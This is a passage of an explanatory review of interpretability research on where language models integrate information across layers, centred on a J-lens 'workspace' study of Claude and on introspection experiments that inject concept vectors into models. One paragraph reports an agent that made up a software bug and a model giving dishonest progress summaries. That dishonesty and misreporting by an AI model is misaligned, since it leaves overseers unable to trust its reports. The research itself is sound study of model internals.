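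The main peak in intrinsic dimension depends on meaningful text and on training. Intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and an untrained model had no peak. In the peak layers, a text's nearest neighbours were no longer the ones it had at the first layer.

Probes gave a better idea of what changes there. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer to recover superficial facts, such as sentence length, and more abstract ones, such as whether someone had swapped two adjacent words or replaced a word with one that made no sense. Accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply near the start of the peak, while accuracy on the abstract tasks reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. In OPT, where the peak comes later, the abstract tasks also reached their best scores later, and information about length persisted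 into later layers. This suggests that the probe results are tied to the peak rather than to a particular depth.

An earlier peak was also associated with better next-word prediction. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average prediction error was 0.65, but this comes from 15 points from only five models. Cheng and colleagues did not intervene on the layers, so they can't show that the models need the expansion.

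Brain recordings provide some outside support for the peak. Cheng and Antonello (2024) report in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that the layers whose activations best predict people's brain responses to language correspond closely to the layers with high intrinsic dimension. They also found that the first phase, which they call "composition", takes up fewer layers as training continues.

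The valley and the peak can occur in the same region because the two studies measured different things. Skean and colleagues measured how the tokens of one prompt spread out, and the first token can dominate that result. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of passages, which excludes the first token, and counted local dimensions regardless of how much variance each one explains. A model's representations of the tokens in one text can therefore vary mainly along a few directions, while its representations of different texts differ in many small ways. The peak is better evidence about integration because only the last token's representation can include information from the whole passage.

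### What happens between two inputs?

If a model settles on one interpretation of its input, an activation halfway between those of two inputs should end up close to one of them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A), and measured how far the final activation moved as α went from 0 to 1.

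As α increased between two prompts with different implications, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For a pair that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost in proportion to α. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights had almost none. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains large "stable regions" where a model produces nearly the same output.

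This experiment can't locate a middle region, because it changes an early layer and measures the effect only at the end. In one variation, Janiak and colleagues mixed the activations after layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2-1.5B. The change was smoother but still had a clear jump, so at least some of the sharpening happens in the last three quarters of the model. Gurnee and colleagues' test with blended countries is the layer-by-layer counterpart. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Gemma-4-31B has three CKA blocks much like Claude's, so it would be a good model for checking whether blocks and sharp boundaries occur together.

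### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much models depend on each layer and on the layers' order. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they either deleted one layer at a time, so the residual stream bypassed it unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. Without retraining, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions.

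Deleting the first layer made every model spread its predictions over so many words that they became useless. Lad and colleagues think that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, turning tokens into a form that the rest of the network can use. Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in some models, though not in GPT-2. Deleting middle layers did little damage, and swapping them did even less. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first hardly affected how well the model predicted text.

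These results put boundaries very close to the ends of the model. A single layer is 2% to 8% of the total depth, depending on the GPT-2 model, so the sensitive first layer is far shorter than Claude's early block, which covers the first third of the layers.

Lad and colleagues then used other measurements to divide the model into four stages. In the first, attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens and join the pieces of words and names. One head in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B, for example, moves information from the earlier parts of a long word to its last token. In the second stage, the model builds more abstract features. A probe for whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and one about robbery, worked best near the middle of the model. At that depth, the logit lens still showed no confident prediction of the next word.

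The third stage starts around the midpoint, where "prediction neurons" appear. These MLP units strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and are most common at about 85% of depth. Over roughly the last 10%, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons and sharpen the final prediction. Lad and colleagues describe the stage boundaries as approximate and expect that several stages can occur in one layer. The four stages are based on several methods and earlier studies. The deletion results alone would support only a sensitive start, a robust middle and, in some models, a sensitive end.

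### Repeating layers

Repeating a group of layers makes it process its own output. If that output has a different format from the group's usual input, the model should fail, so repetition tests whether the group's input and output have roughly the same format.

Ng (2026) made a 72-billion-parameter model run seven of its middle layers twice, without further training, and the modified model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by six benchmarks. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, posted as dnhkng (2026), Ng identifies the model as Qwen2-72B and reports that repeating one layer did nothing, while repeating too many made the model worse. Ng infers that training forms circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

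In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng applied the method to the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B and described three phases. Layers 0 to 5 encode the text, the middle layers, up to about layer 45, carry out the reasoning in a form that does not depend on the language, and the rest turn the result into a particular language. The main evidence is that activations in the middle phase depend much more on a text's subject than on its language. This comes closer than the other findings to showing a common format, but it shows only that different languages share the format, not that many computations use it.

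Ng used a model that predicted scores to search about two million ways of repeating layers. Simple blocks of adjacent middle layers did better than complicated combinations. One of the most efficient changes was at layer 33, just past the midpoint. It improved the score on a test of emotional intelligence and added 1.56% more computation, which matches one extra layer in 64. If the change repeated only that layer, then repeating a single layer can help after all, which weakens the idea that circuits are indivisible. With so many candidates, though, some would score well by chance.

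Repeating layers outside the middle can also help. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention parts of layers and found that duplicating the first few often gave a significant improvement. Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers, and benchmark scores rose when the blocks were 80% to 90% of the way through the model, probably because the extra layers sharpened the prediction. A gain from repeating the middle layers is therefore evidence about their format, but it doesn't show that more computation helps only there.

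### The locations side by side

| What researchers measured | Models | Where it falls, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy between heads or experts | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V2 Lite | Highest in the middle layers, with no stated edges |
| Usefulness for 32 text tasks | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | Best layer often near 50% |
| Intrinsic dimension | Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo | Peak from about 20% to 63% |
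| Intrinsic dimension | OPT | Peak from 53% to 72% |
| Jumps between two inputs | Qwen2, OLMo | Not located, but partly after 25% |
| Damage from deleting or swapping layers | GPT-2, Pythia | Greatest at the first layer and, in some models, the last |
| Prediction neurons | 16 models from five families | Begin near 50%, most common near 85% |
| Activations organised by content more than language | Qwen3.5-27B | About 9% to 70% |
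| J-lens statistics and CKA, for comparison | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 38% to 92% |

The ranges with stated edges all include the layers from 53% to 63% of depth, but this is weak agreement, because ranges this wide would probably overlap near the middle anyway. They start anywhere from 9% to 53%. The models also differ from row to row, which makes it hard to tell a disagreement between methods from a difference between models. Differences between models can be large. OPT has the same number of layers as the other four models in its study and is about the same size, but its peak starts a third of the model's depth later. These results are compatible with a boundary at 38% in Claude but don't confirm it.

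This evidence supports the end of Claude's workspace range somewhat better than the J-lens results in open models did. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, suppression neurons become dominant in roughly the last 10% of the layers, close to where Claude's range ends at 92%. The two results are not fully independent, because both depend on how activations affect token scores. Prediction neurons appear much earlier, around the midpoint, so much of the supposed workspace is probably also preparing the next word.

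Some of the disagreement is about what "integrate" means, and its different senses need not start and end at the same layers. Attention to nearby tokens, which joins the parts of words and names, is a form of pooling and is strongest in the early layers. The peak in intrinsic dimension, where the last token comes to represent the passage more abstractly, starts a little later in most models. Ng's middle phase concerns a common format, which could begin early and last long after the model has combined most of the information.

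### Why can a model do without layers that integrate?

A model can lose any one of its middle layers with little harm, which is odd if those layers do the integrating. Two of the accounts of similar layers that Mahaut and Baroni contrast could explain this. The layers may be redundant, or they may build up features gradually, as in Lad and colleagues' second stage. If they build features gradually, each layer adds a little in a format it shares with its neighbours, so losing one layer does little harm, though losing all of them would ruin the result.

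Both accounts predict that deleting one layer has little effect on a model's predictions, but they differ on the effect of deleting many. If each deletion preserved 95% of the model's top predictions and the losses compounded, removing ten layers would leave about 60% of them. If the layers were redundant, the model would keep far more of its top predictions until the last layer that did the same computation was removed.

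Lad and colleagues found that deleting a layer does more harm than swapping it with its neighbour, which is evidence against pure redundancy. If a layer contributed nothing that its neighbours didn't also supply, deleting it should do no more harm than moving it by one place. The layer therefore contributes something of its own, most of which survives a change of order. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) helps to explain why order matters so little. It reports that the main directions in which adjacent layers act are nearly as unrelated as random ones, as they would be if each layer made its own addition to the stream. The exception was in the middle of a trained OLMo model, where the alignment was 3.8 times the baseline, which suggests that some layers there build directly on the one before.

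Swapping adjacent layers is also a mild test of whether layer order matters. In Claude, the two steps of problems like the spider prompt were typically about 17% of the model's depth apart. That would be about five layers in a 32-layer model, so swapping two adjacent layers would rarely put the second step before the first.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest a third answer, that middle layers seem dispensable because earlier studies removed them and then tested the models on tasks that need little integration. This could be partly right. Lad and colleagues mostly measured next-token predictions on ordinary text, where many words are easy to guess from the few before them. The 5% to 28% of top predictions that changed could include most of the ones that required several facts.

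But the synergy study's results support this explanation less clearly than the study suggests. Switching off synergistic heads had a larger effect than switching off random ones even on open-ended prompts and simple questions, such as how many apples are left after giving away five of 15. To show that difficulty is the reason, the researchers would need to switch off the same heads on easy and hard tasks and compare how much performance drops.

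The puzzle may arise partly because too many layers are called "middle". Cheng and colleagues cite two pruning studies in which removing later layers, apart from the last, did less harm than removing earlier ones. In four of their five models, the peak in intrinsic dimension is mostly over by 63% of depth, and the information that their probes recovered stays available afterwards. Lad and colleagues also find that changes do little harm in the stage that starts around the midpoint, when prediction neurons begin to appear. The layers that can be removed with the least harm may therefore come mostly after those that combine the information, even where a single block of similar layers contains both.

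## Do the workspace layers hold what Claude can report?

A layer can contain combined information that the model cannot put into words. Gurnee and colleagues tested how Claude's activations relate to its verbal reports by editing the activations along J-lens directions, each of which on average makes Claude more likely to say a particular word. Most of their experiments compare directions within the workspace range, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and only a few compare sets of layers. The results are therefore better evidence about which directions Claude reports from than about which layers.

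### Naming a chosen item

In the simplest experiment, Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, a country or an animal, and then names it in one word. Gurnee and colleagues used 14 categories and applied the lens at the colon just before the name. In each category, the lens ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as Claude's output scores did, and the two rankings became more similar towards the end of the workspace.

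They then intervened when Claude was about to say "Soccer", subtracting the part of the activation along the "Soccer" direction and adding an equal amount along "Rugby", at every token position. Claude answered "Rugby". In the full test, they picked replacements at random from outside Claude's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials.

That number mostly confirms that the lens does its job, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection with verbal report follows "by construction".

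A more informative comparison uses concept vectors made without the lens. The researchers recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when they repeated the naming swap with both parts scaled to the same size, the J-space part brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

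The 59% and 5% compare the effects of the two parts when both are scaled to the same size, not how much each contributes to an ordinary report. In the original vector, a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equal scaling makes it almost four times stronger relative to the remainder.

The remainder's 5% effect could also have been indirect, if later layers used the remainder to work out the concept again and wrote the result into the J-space. To block this, the researchers repeated the edit while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unedited run, at every layer and position. The effect fell to zero. But near the output, the J-lens direction for a word is almost the same as the direction that makes Claude say it, so clamping every layer would stop Claude from naming the new item by nearly any route. The clamp is more informative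 in tests where the concept is not itself the answer.

### Reporting an injected thought

The second kind of report concerns content that Claude is not about to say. Using a prompt adapted from earlier work on introspection, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They began Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. When no thought was injected, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at a comma in the user's message. This suggested that Claude drew its answer partly from J-space content at earlier positions.

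They tested this by adding one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to every token of the user's message. They repeated this for 100 concepts at a range of strengths, and Claude named the injected concept in most trials. It did not write "lightning" elsewhere in its answer, which suggests that the injection had not simply made the word more likely everywhere. The J-space part of an ordinary concept vector produced reports nearly as often as a J-lens vector. The rest of the ordinary vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp.

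The researchers supplied the claim of detection, so the test measures which concept Claude names, not whether it notices an injection. In the "elephant" answer, for example, Claude named a thought that nobody had injected. By Lindsey's conditions for introspection, the test is good evidence that Claude's report depends on its internal state, but weak evidence that Claude registers that state before describing it. The results are broken down by injection strength rather than by layer, so they don't show at which layers an injection becomes reportable.

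### The heads that carry the content

The injected concept is in the user's message and the report comes later, so attention heads have to carry the concept from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues examined the heads' weights to find those best suited to this. Let W_OV be the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes, and let v be a word's J-lens vector. They measured how large W_OV v was compared with the output for random directions, and whether it was more similar to v than to other words' vectors. They ranked every head in the workspace layers on both measures, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". Most of these were in the first half of the workspace.

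Removing the broadcast heads cut the rate at which Claude reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers raised the rate slightly. The effect was also fairly specific. On ordinary text, removing the broadcast heads changed Claude's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

Matching the layers makes this a strong control, and it shows that the broadcast heads matter more for these reports than other heads in the same layers. It can't show that the workspace layers matter more than other layers, because the researchers took heads only from the workspace. In their commentary on the study, Butlin and colleagues add that the scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, so the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly.

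Measurements on the MLPs do cover the whole model. Before the workspace, the next MLP responds to a J-lens vector about as strongly as to a random direction. Within the workspace the response rises to roughly ten times that level, and it falls again in the last layers. This fits the proposed range well, though a lens that failed in the early layers would also give a weak response there. Another measurement, which doesn't use the lens, compares the directions that MLP neurons write along with the attention weights of adjacent layers. These directions match the weights moderately better than random directions do, but only around the start of the workspace. This independently supports a change near layer 38 but gives little evidence of where the workspace ends.

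### Early and late workspace layers

The most direct comparison between layers uses sentences that imply a concept without naming it. For example, a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude either to name the country or to name a country the sentence was not describing. They kept the 63 items on which Claude reliably did both, then removed the J-lens direction for the implied concept at either layers 38–54 or 75–92.

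Removing the concept of France from the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France", whether it was supposed to say the word or avoid it, as expected if those layers prepare the word. Removing the concept from the early layers barely affected Claude's ability to say "France" when it was supposed to, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Removing a different concept from the same category by the same amount raised the error rate only slightly.

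So Claude seems to need the early J-space content to hold the word back. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps people suppress automatic responses.

The result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the workspace claim, that Claude reports from the whole range of workspace layers. If it did, removing "France" from a third of those layers should have made France harder to name. Later layers may restore the concept from content outside the J-space, or from positions where the J-lens direction captures it poorly. In either case, a report need not depend on the layers where the concept first becomes readable through the lens.

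### Removing the active directions

Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space at once. At every token, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and deleted the activation's component along each. They skipped any direction whose word was among Claude's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Across a set of 14 tasks, Claude still classified sentiment, judged grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from a passage about as well as before. Its translations, summaries, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when Claude wrote out its working. The researchers attribute this to the text holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise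 have to hold.

They interpret the pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but it also nearly matches a division between producing new words and choosing from options in the prompt. Performance dropped on trivia questions, which often need only one remembered fact, but not on the multiple-choice questions. We would expect much the same split if deleting word directions mainly made it harder to come up with words. Skipping the most likely next tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it, because J-lens directions also promote words that come later.

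The same doubt applies to an experiment on Claude's accounts of experience. The researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness and deleted the ten most active directions at layers 38–54. Claude still wrote fluently about its processing, but sounded more mechanical and detached. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses with three yes-or-no questions about experiential language, and the scores dropped sharply in all three of the larger models tested. Edits of the same size along other directions left the scores near their usual level. Before the deletion, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%.

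The deletion also affected Claude's writing about subjects other than itself. When the researchers asked it to describe a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years, the description stayed detailed but read more like a log of events. Its short stories also used less experiential language and were only modestly worse. The deletion therefore weakens a general tendency to write about experience. It does not show that Claude's original account described a real state, and the researchers had no independent measurement of such a state to check the account against.

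The researchers used layers 38–54 because deleting more directions, or working in later layers, tended to make the answers incoherent, so the experiment doesn't distinguish these layers from others either.

### Is the argument circular?

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the J-space itself rather than any single experiment. Hoel argues that global workspace theory, reduced to its minimum, is a theory of reportability, which is scientifically trivial. If researchers choose directions for their effect on words, editing those directions will naturally change what the model says, and adding controls to the edits can't fix this.

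This criticism is largely right about the naming test. Answering it requires evidence from tasks in which Claude uses a concept without saying it.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the two-step test on 90 prompts, again using vectors made without the lens. For an unspoken intermediate such as China, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all intermediates. They split the result as before and swapped each part for the matching part of another concept. The J-space part explained about 10–15% of the variance.

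| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of an independent vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The clamp is much more convincing here because it fixes "China" and not the answer, such as "Beijing" (unless the answer is among the related words it also covers). Most of the remainder's effect on the answer seems to pass through the J-space. But 28% is far more than the 5% in the naming test, so content outside the J-space affects reasoning more than it affects reports.

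The evidence from arithmetic is clearer. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later layers carried out the rest of the calculation with the new value. If the "63" direction had only pushed Claude towards saying "63", the two edits should have had the same effect.

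In the experiment on line lengths, the researchers also asked Claude for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, written as a word. Claude answered "F", for a number in the forties. Changing the forties to the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "S", though Claude never stated a number. The same edit did not change Claude's line breaks, which also depend on the count.

The Spanish-to-French swap supports the same distinction, but less securely. In a sample of only eight passages, it changed Claude's answers about the language but did not affect its Spanish continuation. The researchers made the swap at the tokens of the question, so Claude could have used unedited information from the passage to continue the text. However, the same information was available when Claude had to name the language, and the swap still changed its answer.

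These results rule out the possibility that J-lens directions affect only word choice. They don't resolve a subtler selection problem that Butlin and colleagues point out. The lens selects directions with large effects on later computation, so it may collect directions that are influential for many unrelated reasons. If so, finding that they have unusually broad effects would not show that they belong to one system.

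How broadly a swap works also varies with the kind of concept. In the 192 trials that applied one swap to several questions about the same concept, swaps between countries produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between number words at normal strength did so in none of 48. The arithmetic results show that Claude can use J-lens directions for numbers, but evidently not in every task.

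If Claude's silent reasoning uses representations of what it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change its behavior when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty when asked to pause, using only the text of the reflections as the training target. They then gave it the history of an agent that had made up a software bug and asked it for a progress summary. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the extra training. On a second benchmark, the same kind of deletion reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda likes the technique but thinks that several theories of how language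 models work could have predicted the result.

Hoel's charge of triviality would therefore apply to defining consciousness as reportability and then finding it in a model that can report. But the experiments found that directions identified through their connection to speech also carry intermediate results that the model never speaks. This finding is not trivial, and the experiments could have failed to show it. Nanda sees no good alternative explanation for several of the results. In one of them, changing the planned last word in a rhyming poem from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

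### How far does the workspace comparison go?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) judge the results by two criteria. The first is global availability, the capacity to select information and use it flexibly, which they think the J-space provides. The second is self-monitoring, the capacity to gather information about oneself and reason with it, of which they see preliminary signs.

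One possible sign comes from a test in which Claude was told not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials with the finished model, compared with 17% with the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, may have produced those words.

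Dehaene and Naccache also note a limit on what Claude can report. In earlier work by the same team, a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. The later arithmetic experiment fits this finding. Replacing the intermediate result, 21, in the J-space changed Claude's answer, but replacing either of the numbers added to get it, 4 or 17, had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Claude may be able to report a result without access to the steps that produced it, as is often true of people.

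About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, while the capacity of human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items. But several directions can express one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present across the workspace layers at any point, and one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once Claude had read the first few. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate thoughts.

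Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about calling this a workspace. They find strong evidence that Claude can report some of its representations and reason flexibly with them. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A traditional workspace would also connect specialised modules and broadcast the same information to all of them, and the study does not identify such modules in Claude. Nobody yet knows how content enters the J-space, so a shared entry mechanism is still a guess.

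All of these questions are about access. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Every experiment in the study measures access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether phenomenal consciousness comes with it.

Dehaene and Naccache think the distinction separates nothing real, because on their theory being conscious of something is the same as its entering the global workspace. A machine could in principle be conscious in this sense. They still think Claude differs from people in ways that call for caution, including its lack of a body and of lasting memories of events.

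Butlin and colleagues think that access might not be enough for experience. Scientists developed workspace theory mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in human brains. These comparisons can miss conditions that living human brains always meet, such as being made of living cells or regulating a body. Butlin and colleagues think the study modestly raises the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

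Claude's flattened accounts of experience can't settle this disagreement, because deleting the directions for "thinking" and "feeling" should make its prose more detached whether or not Claude had any experience to describe.

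## At which layers do self-report experiments in other studies succeed or fail?

In a self-report experiment, the researcher sets an internal state at one layer, a probe or lens may read it at others, and still other layers turn it into an answer. These layers can be far apart. An injection affects only the layers after it, so if injecting a concept works best two-thirds of the way through a model, the layers that detect it must be in the last third. Several researchers have run such experiments without using a similarity matrix to choose their layers, so their results are a separate check on the idea of a middle region, though some tried only one depth.

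### Injected concepts in Claude

Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey built concept vectors from "Tell me about" prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues later did, and added one to Claude's activations from just before the question until the end of its reply. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

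At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Guessing can't explain the 20% success rate, especially since Claude also had to name the right word.

Claude reported injected concepts most successfully when Lindsey injected them about two-thirds of the way through the model. At later layers, Claude sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognised one only after saying the word. The exact peak is uncertain, because a success rate of 20% over 50 words has a standard error of about six percentage points. But the same layer also worked best in a second experiment, in which Claude had to report a word injected over a sentence and copy the sentence correctly.

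Lindsey injected each vector into the same layer it was taken from. An early layer could therefore do badly because it doesn't yet represent the concept well, or because later layers don't pass the injection on to the report, and the peak alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Another kind of report depended on a different layer. Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude more often accepted it as intended. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the model's midpoint and was ineffective at the layer two-thirds of the way through. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect, so Claude seems to check its earlier activations for an intention. Lindsey concludes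 that models have several introspective mechanisms.

Both peaks lie between 38% and 92% of model depth, the workspace range in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that range covers 54% of the depth, so two randomly placed peaks would both fall inside it about 29% of the time.

### How an early injection reaches the answer

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* traces how a self-report forms in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, from the injection of a concept vector to the answer. The model must say which of ten labelled words in the prompt received the vector, or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, before the model has written any text it could use as evidence.

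Averaged over six sets of labels, the models identified the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. The experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for ordinary concepts.

The researchers tried every layer and found that the injection worked best very early, at layer 3 of 36 in Qwen and at the first layer in the other two models.

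The answer nevertheless formed in the middle of each model. At the last token of the prompt, the activations in some intermediate layers already differed between trials where the model would name a position and trials where it would answer "none". The specific position became readable in later layers. When the researchers grouped the activations into clusters, the match between clusters and positions jumped at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen (67% of the way through), layer 17 of 32 in Llama (53%) and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma (60%).

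In each of those layers, one or two attention heads, which the researchers call router heads, help select the position. They attend to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer on average, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

Another group of 32 heads, the gate heads, influences whether the model reports a position at all. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model reported positions much less often, even though the router heads still carried a position. The researchers also combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

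So noticing a change and locating it are at least partly separate steps. This is relevant to Lindsey's condition that a model must register its state before describing it. If the injected vector translated directly into a label, supplying the position through the router heads should have been enough.

The depth of the gate heads is less certain than that of the router heads. The researchers tested individual heads throughout the model to find the router heads, but they looked for gate heads only between the layer where the two kinds of outcome began to separate and the layer just before the router heads. Across the three models, this covered 41% to 64% of depth. In Gemma they also searched further back, from layer 12 to layer 27. Random selection would have put about 18 of the 32 heads in layers 12 to 20, but they found only five there when selecting heads to switch reports on and two when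 selecting heads to switch them off. An early gate in Gemma is therefore unlikely. They did not search for gate heads in the layers after the router heads.

### A signal that fades before the output

A model may also form the right answer internally and then give the wrong one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection in the next turn. The model could detect the injection only through the attention keys and values it had stored from the first turn.

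When the prompt only described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48 and differed most around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The signal then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Layer 48 is 75% of the way through the model and the peak is at 91% to 97%, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say the signal emerges in "middle layers". They found the same late drop in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

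The signal could have formed before layer 48, because the logit lens often fails at earlier layers, as it did in Claude below layer 58. It also measures the tendency to say "yes", which is closer to preparing an answer than to holding the injected concept.

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post by Thebes on the same Qwen model, shows two rises in "yes". The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with the long prompt and a strong injection. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, also appeared to a lesser extent without any injection, so part of what the final layers remove may be a false alarm.

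It is also unclear whether these late layers suppress introspection in particular. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept was present in earlier layers but had faded to its usual level by the last layer. Late layers may weaken any content that the next word doesn't need. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training could have taught the model to deny unusual abilities. They cite Uzay Macar and colleagues, who raised detection in Gemma-3-27B from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing directions linked to refusal, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on Qwen's late layers, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism causes the drop there.

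They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. A perfect readout would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits about the concept. The logit lens recovered up to 1.66 bits near layer 62, with a prompt that left the model's yes-or-no detection at chance. The late layers can therefore contain information about an injected concept that doesn't help the model say whether there was an injection.

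### Pain that a probe can find but the model doesn't name

Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the most extensive negative result. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other negative states. Ferrara added this direction while models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing as the options.

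The injections were in the middle of the models, after layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and after layer 38 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Ferrara compared each report with one from a text-only control, in which the model was given the same altered answer but no longer had the direction in its activations. Ferrara also tested the two Qwen models with extra training that stopped them from denying feelings.

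The smaller models produced no reports of pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter model, with or without the extra training, named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

A linear probe could still detect the state when the models answered. At the last token before the report, in a late layer, it separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% with the text alone. In a closer study of Llama with seven conditions, the probe became nearly perfect at layer 17, the first layer where this token could attend to the injected activations, and its accuracy stayed above 99% through the last layer.

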